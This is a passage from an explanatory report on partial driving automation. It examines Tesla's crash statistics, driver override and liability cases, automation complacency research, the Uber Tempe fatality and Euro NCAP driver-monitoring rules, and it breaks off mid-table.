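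In more recent data from PARTS, cars with lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance, which steers a drifting car back, had 5.3% fewer single-vehicle crashes in which they left the road. Cars that also had lane centring had 4.4% fewer, so continuous steering brought no visible improvement over occasional corrections.

David Harkey, the president of IIHS, compares partial automation with power windows and heated seats. That may be too dismissive, because drivers seldom had the older systems switched on, but nobody has shown from crash records that drivers are safer supervising a machine than driving with AEB. In Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024), General Motors describes Super Cruise as an enhancement to the driving experience, not a safety feature.

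### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla claims far more for FSD. In a letter to NHTSA of 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote that Tesla's chief financial officer had reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than a human-driven one, and that Musk had displayed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes" (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The senators relied largely on a Reuters investigation by Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy, published on 28 May, which criticised the method behind such figures.

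Tesla counted crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are milder. Suppose two equally safe fleets each have 100 tow-away crashes over the same distance, and airbags go off in 40 of each fleet's crashes. Comparing the 40 from one fleet with the 100 from the other would show a 60% reduction that doesn't exist. The senators point out that federal data include a separate category for airbag crashes, which Tesla could have used.

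The comparison is also between fairly new Teslas and the average car on US roads, which is much older and less likely to have modern safety features. Automatic emergency braking alone prevents about half of crashes into the vehicle ahead, so part of any advantage would remain even if every Tesla driver switched FSD off.

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active at impact or within the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds. A short window can exclude a crash in which FSD created a danger and the driver took over but could not escape it, while a long one can include crashes that the driver caused alone, half a minute after switching the system off. A careful analyst would therefore publish results for both windows.

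Finally, Tesla depends on its cars to transmit the data. It acknowledges in its safety report that poor mobile reception or damage to the car's communication system can prevent this. The senators cite Philip Koopman, an independent specialist in automated-vehicle safety, who says the most violent crashes may therefore leave no record. This has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes.

Former Tesla employees who labelled video for training described cars hitting a concrete wall and nearly hitting children. Their accounts are evidence that such failures happened, but not of how often they happened.

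The senators' letter does not include a reply from Tesla to the Reuters criticism. Tesla could fairly argue that its critics have found weaknesses in its comparison but have not shown that FSD is dangerous. Outsiders cannot determine whether it is, because NHTSA does not require carmakers to report how many miles their systems drive, and Tesla asks the agency to withhold details of its crashes. A fair test would compare similar drivers in the same Tesla model on the same kinds of road, with FSD on and off. Even that test would measure FSD only under a driver's supervision. If drivers prevent most of the crashes that FSD would otherwise cause, a low crash rate is partly due to them and would not predict how the car would do with a less careful driver.

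### Who should have the last word

When the driver of a Level 2 car disagrees with what the system is doing, the driver can normally overrule it by steering, braking or pressing the accelerator.

On 19 June 2026, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 drove through the front of a house near Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman who lived there. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (FSD) on a residential street with a 30 mph limit. The NTSB's preliminary report, quoted in Covering Katy News' *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash*, says that he "manually overrode FSD (Supervised) by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%". The car went straight on at a junction where traffic must turn right, and was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

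The data match what Tesla said a few days after the crash, and The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* says they support the company's argument that the driver caused the crash. The data do not show why he pressed the accelerator. Campbell (2026) reports in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that the driver never used the brake and said he had passed out. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter. The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause, and NHTSA is also investigating.

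The usual argument for letting the driver override the machine is that the machine may be wrong. If the car mistakes a bridge for an obstacle and brakes, the driver must be able to keep it moving before a truck hits it from behind. A driver caught on a railway crossing may need full power to get clear. The law also holds the driver responsible, which would be unfair if the driver were denied control.

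This reasoning assumes that the driver meant to press that pedal. Sometimes the driver has mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or has fallen ill. A fully pressed accelerator gives the same 100% sensor reading in each case, so a car that always responds to the pedal has no protection against a driver who has lost control of it.

Designers could treat braking and accelerating differently. Either the driver or the machine could start braking, as under the OR rule for two detectors, and the driver could cancel needless braking with a brief, deliberate action. The machine could also limit acceleration when several signs together suggest an error, such as an accelerator pressed to the floor, a speed far above the limit and a road that is about to end. Requiring several signs makes the car less likely to withhold power from someone escaping danger. But the machine would need an accurate map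 and working sensors, and it would still eventually withhold power from some drivers who had good reason to accelerate. Such a limit might have prevented the Katy crash if the car could have detected the problem early enough, but the preliminary findings do not establish how early it could have done so.

### Blame and the backup role

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish makes a broader criticism of using people as backups for machines. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the system and its makers by taking the blame for a failure the operator had little control over. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both stressed the operators' mistakes more than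 the systems that had shaped those mistakes.

For driver assistance, the objection is that a maker can call the driver responsible without giving the driver a realistic chance to do the job. The test-track experiment supports this, since more than a quarter of the drivers failed to respond to a silent failure even though they had received instructions and were watching the road. Blaming them would do little for the next group, who would probably fail at a similar rate. Long stretches of reliable automation also tend to make people less attentive, so the product may make drivers worse at the supervision its manual requires of them.

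But the backup role serves a practical purpose as well as a legal one. Most of the drivers on the test track avoided the object, and in the MIT study of Autopilot, drivers reportedly acted before the problem developed in about nine out of ten tricky situations. Holding drivers responsible also gives them a reason to watch. If the maker carried all the blame, a driver could look at a phone at 70 mph without being held responsible for a crash.

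A jury can also divide blame, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The crash happened in the Florida Keys on 25 April 2019. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. Tesla has said that McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

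In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. It awarded about $43 million in compensatory damages against the company and $200 million in punitive damages. The jury could accept that McGee had behaved recklessly and still hold Tesla partly liable for the car and for what the company had led him to expect of it.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association has sided with Tesla, arguing that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*).

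The association has a point, since no design can stop every reckless act. But a driver reaching for a phone is foreseeable, and a maker that relies on drivers' attention can be expected to plan for lapses in it. Plaintiffs' lawyers, who profit from such cases, argue in Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026) that liability encourages companies to make safer products. Elish's objection is somewhat weaker if makers have to pay when their designs contribute to a driver's failure, because they then have a financial reason to improve the backup as well as the machine.

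The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. The limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $172 million and leave the division of fault unchanged. Tesla wants the court to set aside the whole verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, rather than a defect in the car. The appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026, according to Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

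## Automation complacency

Automation complacency occurs when a person who has come to rely on an automated system checks it less. On the first day with a car that has adaptive cruise control, a driver approaching a queue would watch the brake lights ahead and keep a foot near the pedal. After months in which the system has slowed for every queue, the same driver may look at the scenery instead. The driver can see and understand traffic as well as before, but checks less often.

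### Complacency and its neighbours

Several other problems look similar from outside the car.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Attention fades during a long, uneventful watch, with or without automation | After an hour of steering along an empty desert road, a driver is slow to notice a deer |
| Automation bias | A person trusts a machine's output over other evidence | A driver changes lanes because the blind-spot light is off, although the mirror shows a motorcycle |
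| Ordinary distraction | Another activity takes the person's attention | A driver reads a text message in a car with no driver assistance |
| Deliberate misuse | A person knowingly defeats a rule or safeguard | A driver hangs a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand |
| Loss of skill | An ability fades for lack of practice | After years of mostly automated driving, a driver sees a hazard in time but brakes too gently |

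Distraction and complacency often occur together. A driver who reads messages while lane centring is on is distracted, and is also complacent if they would have left the phone alone with it off. Researchers can separate the two by comparing the same drivers with the automation on and off. A single crash offers no such comparison, so nobody can be sure whether George McGee, the driver in the Benavides case, would have bent down for his phone if Autopilot had been off.

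NASA's scheme for classifying aviation incidents defines complacency partly as an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted in Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*). It is hard to judge when this assumption is unjustified, because users of a machine that nearly always works have good reason to assume it is working now.

### Bainbridge's argument

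In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's remaining work is therefore not representative of the old job. In a car, the system handles hours of ordinary lane-keeping, and the driver has to respond to situations such as a stopped vehicle in the dark.

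Taking over also requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. According to Bainbridge, an expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner. But when the operator has to step in, something has usually gone wrong, so the task takes more skill than normal.

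The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who looks up from a phone has a few seconds to find out whether the next lane is free and how close the car behind is.

Citing laboratory research on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source of information effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor for rare faults. But someone must then notice when the alarm fails, and an operator will not check it carefully if it has worked well for a long time.

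Designers automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether the machine is doing it properly. If the machine makes the decisions because human judgment is not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for rejecting one. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that automation gives people a supervisory job that only someone actively controlling the process could do well. The systems that fail least often may therefore need the most investment in operator training.

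Not all of this carries over to cars. Most people who use partial automation still steer and brake for themselves on many trips, which slows the loss of skill. They can also easily judge some of the machine's decisions without following a neural network's calculations, because they can see for themselves when, for example, a car is blocking the lane.

Bainbridge's point about time applies more strongly on the road than in many plants, where operators may have minutes to work out what has happened. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process. The night scene leaves two and a half seconds, so by her standard the main safeguard should be automatic braking rather than the driver.

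She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and warned that a controller can hide a growing fault by correcting for it. Lane centring might hide a slowly deflating tyre by steering against the pull until it reaches its limit. The driver, who had felt nothing unusual, would then take over a car that was already hard to control.

### Experiments in a flight simulation

A decade later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in total. The group's 1992 report gives more detail on what appears to be the first experiment, which involved 24 adults.

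On one computer screen, participants used a joystick to keep a target centred, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised software that monitored four gauges. When a gauge's pointer drifted out of position, the software normally turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. Sometimes it missed the fault and a green "OK" light stayed on, a silent failure like that of a Level 2 car that does not react to an obstacle. The participant then had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice it and press a key.

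Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For participants in the constant-reliability condition, the software caught the same number in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed twelve blocks over four sessions, and the software stopped working for the last two blocks.

The researchers told all participants that the software was imperfect, that they had to catch whatever it missed, and that they should focus on the joystick and the fuel.

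In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the software's misses they caught, but they did in each of the other eleven. The group whose software varied in reliability was catching more than 80% after the fourth block, while detection stayed low in the group whose software had constant reliability. When the software stopped working, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group.

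In the other experiment, people had only the gauges to monitor, and they detected the software's failures very efficiently whether its reliability was constant or variable. The poor detection therefore depended on having other work to do. Similarly, someone who only watches the road may catch most of a car's mistakes, but a driver whose hands and feet are free can easily find something else to do.

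The level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group. People whose software missed seven faults in every block were about as poor at catching them as people whose software missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected consistency to matter, because people form an early judgment of a machine and stop revising it when its behaviour never changes. They were somewhat surprised that the level of reliability did not matter. A driver might stop checking even a mediocre system if it fails about as often every day.

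Even the better software missed one fault in eight, far more than a driver would tolerate in a car. The researchers suggested that complacency could still limit performance when automation is 99% to 100% reliable, but they did not test that range. Their participants also faced no risk if they missed a fault.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey drew on research with both novices and experts. They concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that simple practice does not remove it. They also found that complacency overlaps with automation bias, since attention is central to both.

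### Whether looking away is a mistake

Checking an automated system takes time and attention, and the more reliable the system is, the less often a check finds a problem. A person with several tasks should arguably spend less time on the one that rarely needs help. Even someone who divides attention perfectly will miss a failure that happens while they are looking elsewhere, so a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency. To judge whether someone was complacent, researchers need to know how often an ideal observer would have checked.

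*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes one way to determine whether people are complacent about automation. The model calculates the best division of attention in a flight simulation where one of the tasks is automated, and assigns a penalty to how participants actually divided theirs. The best division was the same regardless of the automation's reliability, so in that simulation at least, greater reliability was not a reason to check the automated task less often.

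The 1992 results also give some evidence against the idea that participants whose automation had constant reliability made a sensible trade-off, neglecting the gauges to do better at the other two tasks. If they had, they should have controlled the target or the fuel better. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in either task, although a small gain could easily go unnoticed with 24 participants.

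Looking away briefly can seem reasonable to a driver because each glance carries little risk, but the risk adds up across many drivers. Suppose, for illustration, that a car has one dangerous failure per 10,000 miles. A two-second glance at 70 mph covers 62 metres, so the chance that a failure begins during it is about 1 in 260,000. A driver may accept that risk to read an urgent message. If a million drivers each take a hundred such glances a day, about 385 failures a day will begin while the driver is looking away. Some of the people hurt will be outside the car and will have had no say in the decision.

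Drivers also have no way of knowing the failure rate. If failures occur at random, a driver who has gone 10,000 miles without a dangerous one can be 95% confident only that they happen less than once in about 3,300 miles. A system far too unreliable to leave unwatched can go a year without a dangerous failure, yet that year feels like good evidence that the system is safe. Drivers who look away may be responding reasonably to what they have seen, and a warning in the manual is unlikely to change that.

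### Why a better machine may not make a safer pair

The dangerous failures that get past both the machine and the driver occur at a rate of

uncaught failures per mile = f × m

where f is the number of dangerous failures per mile and m is the share of them that the driver misses.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a system has one dangerous failure per 1,000 miles and its driver, who has learned to expect failures, misses 5% of them. One failure per 20,000 miles then goes uncaught. Engineers make the system ten times more reliable, so that it fails once per 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses 50% of the failures. The rate of uncaught failures is still one per 20,000 miles.

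If the old values are f₁ and m₁ and the new ones f₂ and m₂, the pair becomes safer only if f₂ × m₂ is less than f₁ × m₁. Rearranging gives

m₂ / m₁ < f₁ / f₂

Making the machine more reliable reduces uncaught failures only if the driver's miss rate grows by a smaller factor than the machine's failure rate shrinks. In the example, both factors are ten, so the rate of uncaught failures stays the same.

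| Dangerous failures | Share the driver misses | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 5% | 1 per 20,000 miles |
| 1 per 5,000 miles | 50% | 1 per 10,000 miles |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 50% | 1 per 20,000 miles |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 20% | 1 per 50,000 miles |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 100% | 1 per 100,000 miles |

In the second row, the machine fails a fifth as often as before, but the driver and machine together are half as safe. A carmaker that tracked only the machine's failures would report a large improvement.

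Complacency can offset only a limited amount of improvement, because a driver cannot miss more than 100% of the machine's failures. If the driver misses 5% at first, that rate can rise at most twentyfold, so reducing the machine's failures by a larger factor makes the pair safer even if the driver falls asleep. A smaller improvement can make the pair less safe if it leads the driver to trust the machine but does not make up for the lost attention. The miss rate may also level off early, as the flight simulation suggests, because people there did no worse with the better software. Any further improvement to the machine would then make the pair safer.

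The share of failures a driver misses can rise even if the driver stays just as attentive. Engineers often fix the easiest failures first, as in the earlier example, where training mostly removed situations a monitor was already catching. If the driver would also have caught those easily, the remaining failures are harder to catch, and the driver will miss a larger share of them.

Even at one uncaught failure per 50,000 miles, the driver may be less safe than if they drove attentively with only automatic emergency braking as a backup.

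### Month-long trials with Volvo drivers

Engineers need to know how drivers' attention changes with experience. IIHS and MIT lent volunteers in the Boston area a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks each and filmed them driving. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

Ian Reagan and colleagues published the first results, from ten drivers, in 2021. IIHS had announced them in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), but later found errors in how analysts had coded the Volvo footage and had all of it recoded. According to the correction, drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

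These large ratios reflect little time spent driving hands-free. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same ten drivers again alongside 19 new ones. With Pilot Assist on, the original ten had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of the time in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two. They used the system for about an hour in total in those last two weeks, so the 6.2% amounts to less than four minutes. In this analysis, the odds of driving hands-free rose by a factor of 9.6 from the first half of the trial to the second. The 17-fold figure comes from the comparison with manual driving and has a 95% confidence interval of 3.4 to 88.

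Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the study, so Reagan and colleagues divided the 29 drivers into three groups. The first update kept lane centring active on more stretches of road, and the second made the hands-on-wheel warnings more urgent. The table shows the share of highway driving time each group spent on activities such as using a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating or grooming.

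| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| After the first update (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Drivers in the first two groups initially spent less time on other activities with Pilot Assist than without it, but after two weeks they spent more. This is consistent with complacency that develops with experience. But some of the change may come from drivers getting used to a borrowed car with cameras in it, since the first group also became more distracted when driving manually. The second group's 24.7% comes from only 36 minutes of driving by ten people, so one driver eating for several minutes could have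 changed it noticeably.

The third group was distracted for about a third of its time with Pilot Assist from the start. These drivers may have trusted the newer software sooner, but unlike the earlier groups, they were also recruited for the amount of highway driving they did. Their training stressed the benefits of the automation, whereas the earlier groups' training had stressed its limits. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggest that spending more time on roads where the system works well may explain the early distraction. That would fit the flight simulation, where steady performance led people to stop checking.

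After adjusting for repeated observations of the same people, the increase in distraction over manual driving was statistically significant for the second group in the last two weeks and for the third group in the first two. For the first group in the last two weeks, the increase was significant for handling a phone and for driving hands-free, but not for all activities combined. The pattern is fairly consistent, but the trial is too small to estimate the size of the effect well. The researchers also recorded what drivers did with their eyes and hands, not how many hazards they missed, so the results cannot be used to estimate m in the calculation.

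### New Tesla users learn the warnings

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a second month-long study, again with MIT. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3, covering just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. At the time, Autopilot checked for attention only by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it sensed none for a while, it displayed a reminder, then added more alerts, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

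The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. A warning was not proof of inattention, because in about half the cases the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds. In 72 cases they did not respond soon enough to stop the warnings from escalating, and 16 of those cases ended in a lockout. One driver was responsible for 12 of these lockouts, so they are weak evidence of how the other thirteen drivers behaved.

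Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% and escalations fell by 64%. Video showed that the drivers had become less attentive. Around each reminder, they looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often than before. They also took their hands off again sooner once the reminder had stopped. Counting only escalations would therefore give the false impression that attention had improved.

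Some of this behavior was probably complacency, but the drivers had also learned exactly how much the car required of them. Someone who nudges the wheel to silence a reminder and goes back to a phone is knowingly getting around the rule, which is closer to deliberate misuse. The study examined drivers' behavior around Autopilot's warnings, so it does not show how often the same people would have looked away in a car without Autopilot. Still, its results suggest that contact with the wheel is a poor sign of attention, and carmakers have since turned to cameras that monitor the driver's face.

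### Why Autopilot owners looked more careful

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT reached a more favourable conclusion in their 2019 study of Tesla owners, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. They found that drivers maintained "functional vigilance", meaning they watched well enough to deal with trouble when it came. In about nine out of ten tricky situations, these drivers reportedly acted before the problem developed.

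This does not necessarily contradict the other studies, because they measured different things. The Volvo trial recorded how drivers spent their time, while Fridman and colleagues recorded how they handled difficult moments. A driver who ate for a quarter of the journey but looked up before each complicated junction would count as distracted in the first study and vigilant in the second.

The MIT researchers examined disengagements, so their result may also leave out Autopilot mistakes that nobody noticed and that did no harm. Suppose drivers overlooked 200 of 1,000 tricky situations without consequence. If they acted early in 90.6% of the other 800, they would have done so in about 725 of the 1,000, or 72.5%. Nobody knows how many situations the method left out, but any omissions make the drivers look more careful than they were.

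The drivers also differed, in that Tesla owners had chosen and paid for their cars, and many had had time to learn where Autopilot performed poorly, while the volunteers in the other studies were borrowing an unfamiliar car for a month. Experience may teach an owner when it is fairly safe to relax, but it can also lead to too much trust.

Perhaps most important, early Autopilot often needed the driver's help. The recordings that Fridman's group used for its earlier work on disagreement contain about 15 disengagements an hour, though not all of them were because of a problem. Frequent difficulties remind drivers to watch the system, much as changing reliability did in the flight simulation. If this explains the owners' vigilance, that vigilance may not last as the system improves. Drivers have far less reason to keep checking a newer system that needs help once a week, so studies of 2017 Volvos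 and early Autopilot may underestimate complacency in newer cars.

### The Tempe crash

Paying someone to watch an automated system does not always prevent complacency. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with an experimental system that Uber intended to do all of the driving. Because the system was still under development, Uber relied on an operator in the driver's seat to intervene when it failed.

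According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It tracked her but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation exceeded the limits Uber had set on its braking. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and left it to the operator to reduce the impact.

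The operator spent much of the approach looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

A driver who was watching the road could probably have stopped in time. The car was travelling at 45 mph (about 20 metres per second), so it was roughly 113 metres away when its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. A driver who took 2.5 seconds to respond and then braked at 7 metres per second squared would have needed about 79 metres to stop. This assumes that a person could have seen Herzberg as early as the sensors did, but the NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

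Uber had also removed other checks. The Volvo came from the factory with forward collision warning, automatic emergency braking and a function for detecting whether the driver was alert. All of them worked when a person drove the test car, but Uber switched them off whenever its computer was driving, which was when the operator had the most opportunity to stop watching. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while General Motors' Cruise kept two. Two operators are less likely to both be looking at a phone than one is alone, although the second would not have been a fully independent check, since both would have sat through the same uneventful trips.

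The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That diagnosis is plausible, since the car was on its second lap of an established test route and had driven itself for about 19 minutes. Few people would watch a video while steering at 45 mph themselves. But she had put the phone by the console at the start of the trip, so deliberate misuse may be part of the explanation. The two explanations are compatible, because she may have learned from earlier trips that she could look away safely.

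The board also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about complacency. A company that relies on one person as the last safeguard needs to know whether that person is watching. The car had a camera pointed at the operator, and after the crash its video showed where she had been looking.

Uber later gave investigators its own estimate that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber also made Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while its own system was driving. The NTSB said this change added a layer of redundancy, and the emergency braking does not depend on anyone paying attention.

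## Monitoring the driver and keeping the driver engaged

After the crash of Uber's test car, investigators could see from the camera inside it where the operator had been looking. A driver monitoring system has to work this out during the drive, while a warning can still help. No sensor measures attention directly, so these systems infer it from the driver's hands, head and eyes.

### What the sensors detect

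The simplest method uses a torque sensor, which measures how hard the driver is turning the steering wheel. Power steering already needs one, so it adds little cost. But it cannot detect a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it, and a weight hung from one side of the wheel produces a steady force that can register as a hand. In the IIHS trial with new Tesla users, about half of the warnings, or roughly one every six miles, went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. The NTSB recommended that six carmakers relying on torque alone develop a better method, and it still rates one company's response unacceptable.

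A contact sensor in the steering wheel rim detects a hand by its effect on an electric field, so the driver does not have to turn the wheel to be detected. It does not monitor the driver's eyes or the other hand, which may be holding a phone. Euro NCAP's *Assessment Protocol* (2021) classes steering-based methods as indirect monitoring and the use of a sensor that observes the driver as direct monitoring.

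Direct monitoring usually uses a camera pointed at the driver's face. Software estimates which way the head points and, in better systems, where the eyes are looking. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns the head, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. A system that tracks only the head will detect a driver who turns to talk to a passenger, but it may miss one who reads a phone on their knee while barely moving their head.

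Dark sunglasses, a low hat, a long fringe or a hand at the top of the wheel can also block the camera's view of the driver. Euro NCAP lets a monitor stop working in these cases if it informs the driver within ten seconds, but this leaves open what the automation should do meanwhile. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (IIHS, 2024) describes tests in which IIHS engineers covered the camera lens and the driver's face. Ford's systems issued an alert at once, while BMW's did not react. According to IIHS, automation should not start if the monitor cannot observe the driver, and should give an alert if it is already running.

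### Looking at the road without following it

Even a perfect camera would measure only where the driver is looking. In the test-track experiment with a silent failure, 21 of 76 drivers hit an object that they were looking at. The NTSB separates deliberate misuse, such as texting, from unintentional disengagement, such as mind-wandering. A camera can catch much of the deliberate misuse because a phone usually draws the driver's eyes away from the road, although Ford's monitor classified looking at a phone held in front of the windshield as looking at the road. A driver whose mind has wandered may look straight ahead for minutes.

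The main objection of the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, to hands-free systems is that eye tracking cannot show whether a driver who is facing the road is thinking about something else (*UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, 2026). Cameras are still useful because they can detect when a driver looks away and will miss a silent hazard. But passing the camera's test is necessary, not sufficient, for supervising the car.

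Sleep is easier to detect than daydreaming because the driver's eyes close. Euro NCAP treats an eye closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep and one of three seconds or more as sleep. Drowsiness develops gradually, so a monitor may take up to ten minutes at the start of a journey to establish the driver's normal behaviour.

### A worked rule for looking away

Euro NCAP gives points to cars that detect two patterns of distraction: a single look away from the road of more than 3 seconds, and a series of shorter glances that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. According to the NTSB's summary of the October 2025 criteria, the driver has to look ahead for 2 seconds to reset the count.

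The table applies these numbers to drivers who repeat the same pattern of glances.

| Each look away | Each look ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 seconds | Any length | Warning 3 seconds into the first look away |
| 1.5 seconds | 1 second | Warning after 16 seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | 2 seconds | No warning, eyes off the road 43% of the time |
| 2.9 seconds | 2 seconds | No warning, eyes off the road 59% of the time |

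In the second row, six complete glances add up to 9 seconds, and the driver reaches 10 seconds during the seventh. In the last two rows, each look ahead clears the count, so the driver can continue indefinitely. The rule catches a driver who barely looks up from a message, but it permits a lot of inattention if the driver looks up properly between glances.

The July 2026 version is looser. It allows a threshold of 3 to 4 seconds for the single look, and it still defines repeated glances as 10 seconds within 30 but accepts other ways of detecting them. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the manufacturer declares its own reset time instead of using a fixed 2 seconds, and the test driver then keeps each look at the road shorter than the declared time. With a declared reset of 1 second, the driver in the second row would never get a warning. However, Euro NCAP has grounds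 to refuse a very short reset, because it says the look ahead should last long enough for the driver to fully interpret the road situation.

Carmakers have a reason to want some freedom here, because driving itself requires looking away from the road ahead. Drivers should check a mirror before changing lanes, but the mirror may be only a few degrees from something irrelevant. Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026) explains that a system that cannot tell the two apart has to apply the 3-second limit to both, so it gives more unwanted alerts. Seeing Machines sells monitoring technology and gains if carmakers need more precise trackers, but the reasoning is sound. Euro NCAP also tests each car on public roads, where the test driver notes needless warnings, and it may withhold the points if the problem is serious.

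A car can respond to a glance without making a sound. Euro NCAP gives points for forward collision warning or AEB that acts at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is distracted, and this change has to take effect within 1 second of the driver looking away. In the earlier example, AEB began braking 1.5 seconds before the expected impact and the car hit the stationary vehicle at about 40 mph. Starting 0.2 seconds earlier would reduce that to about 34 mph. (Euro NCAP checks the adjustment only at speeds up to about 50 mph.)

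If a car makes this adjustment, the maker may let the driver silence distraction warnings for the rest of the journey after acknowledging the first one. This spares the driver repeated alerts, but preventing a crash then depends on AEB again, and AEB may not recognise the stopped car.

### From the first warning to an emergency stop

The table shows what IIHS expects a Level 2 car to do if the driver looks down at 70 mph and does not look up again.

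| Time since the driver stopped attending | What should have happened | Distance covered |
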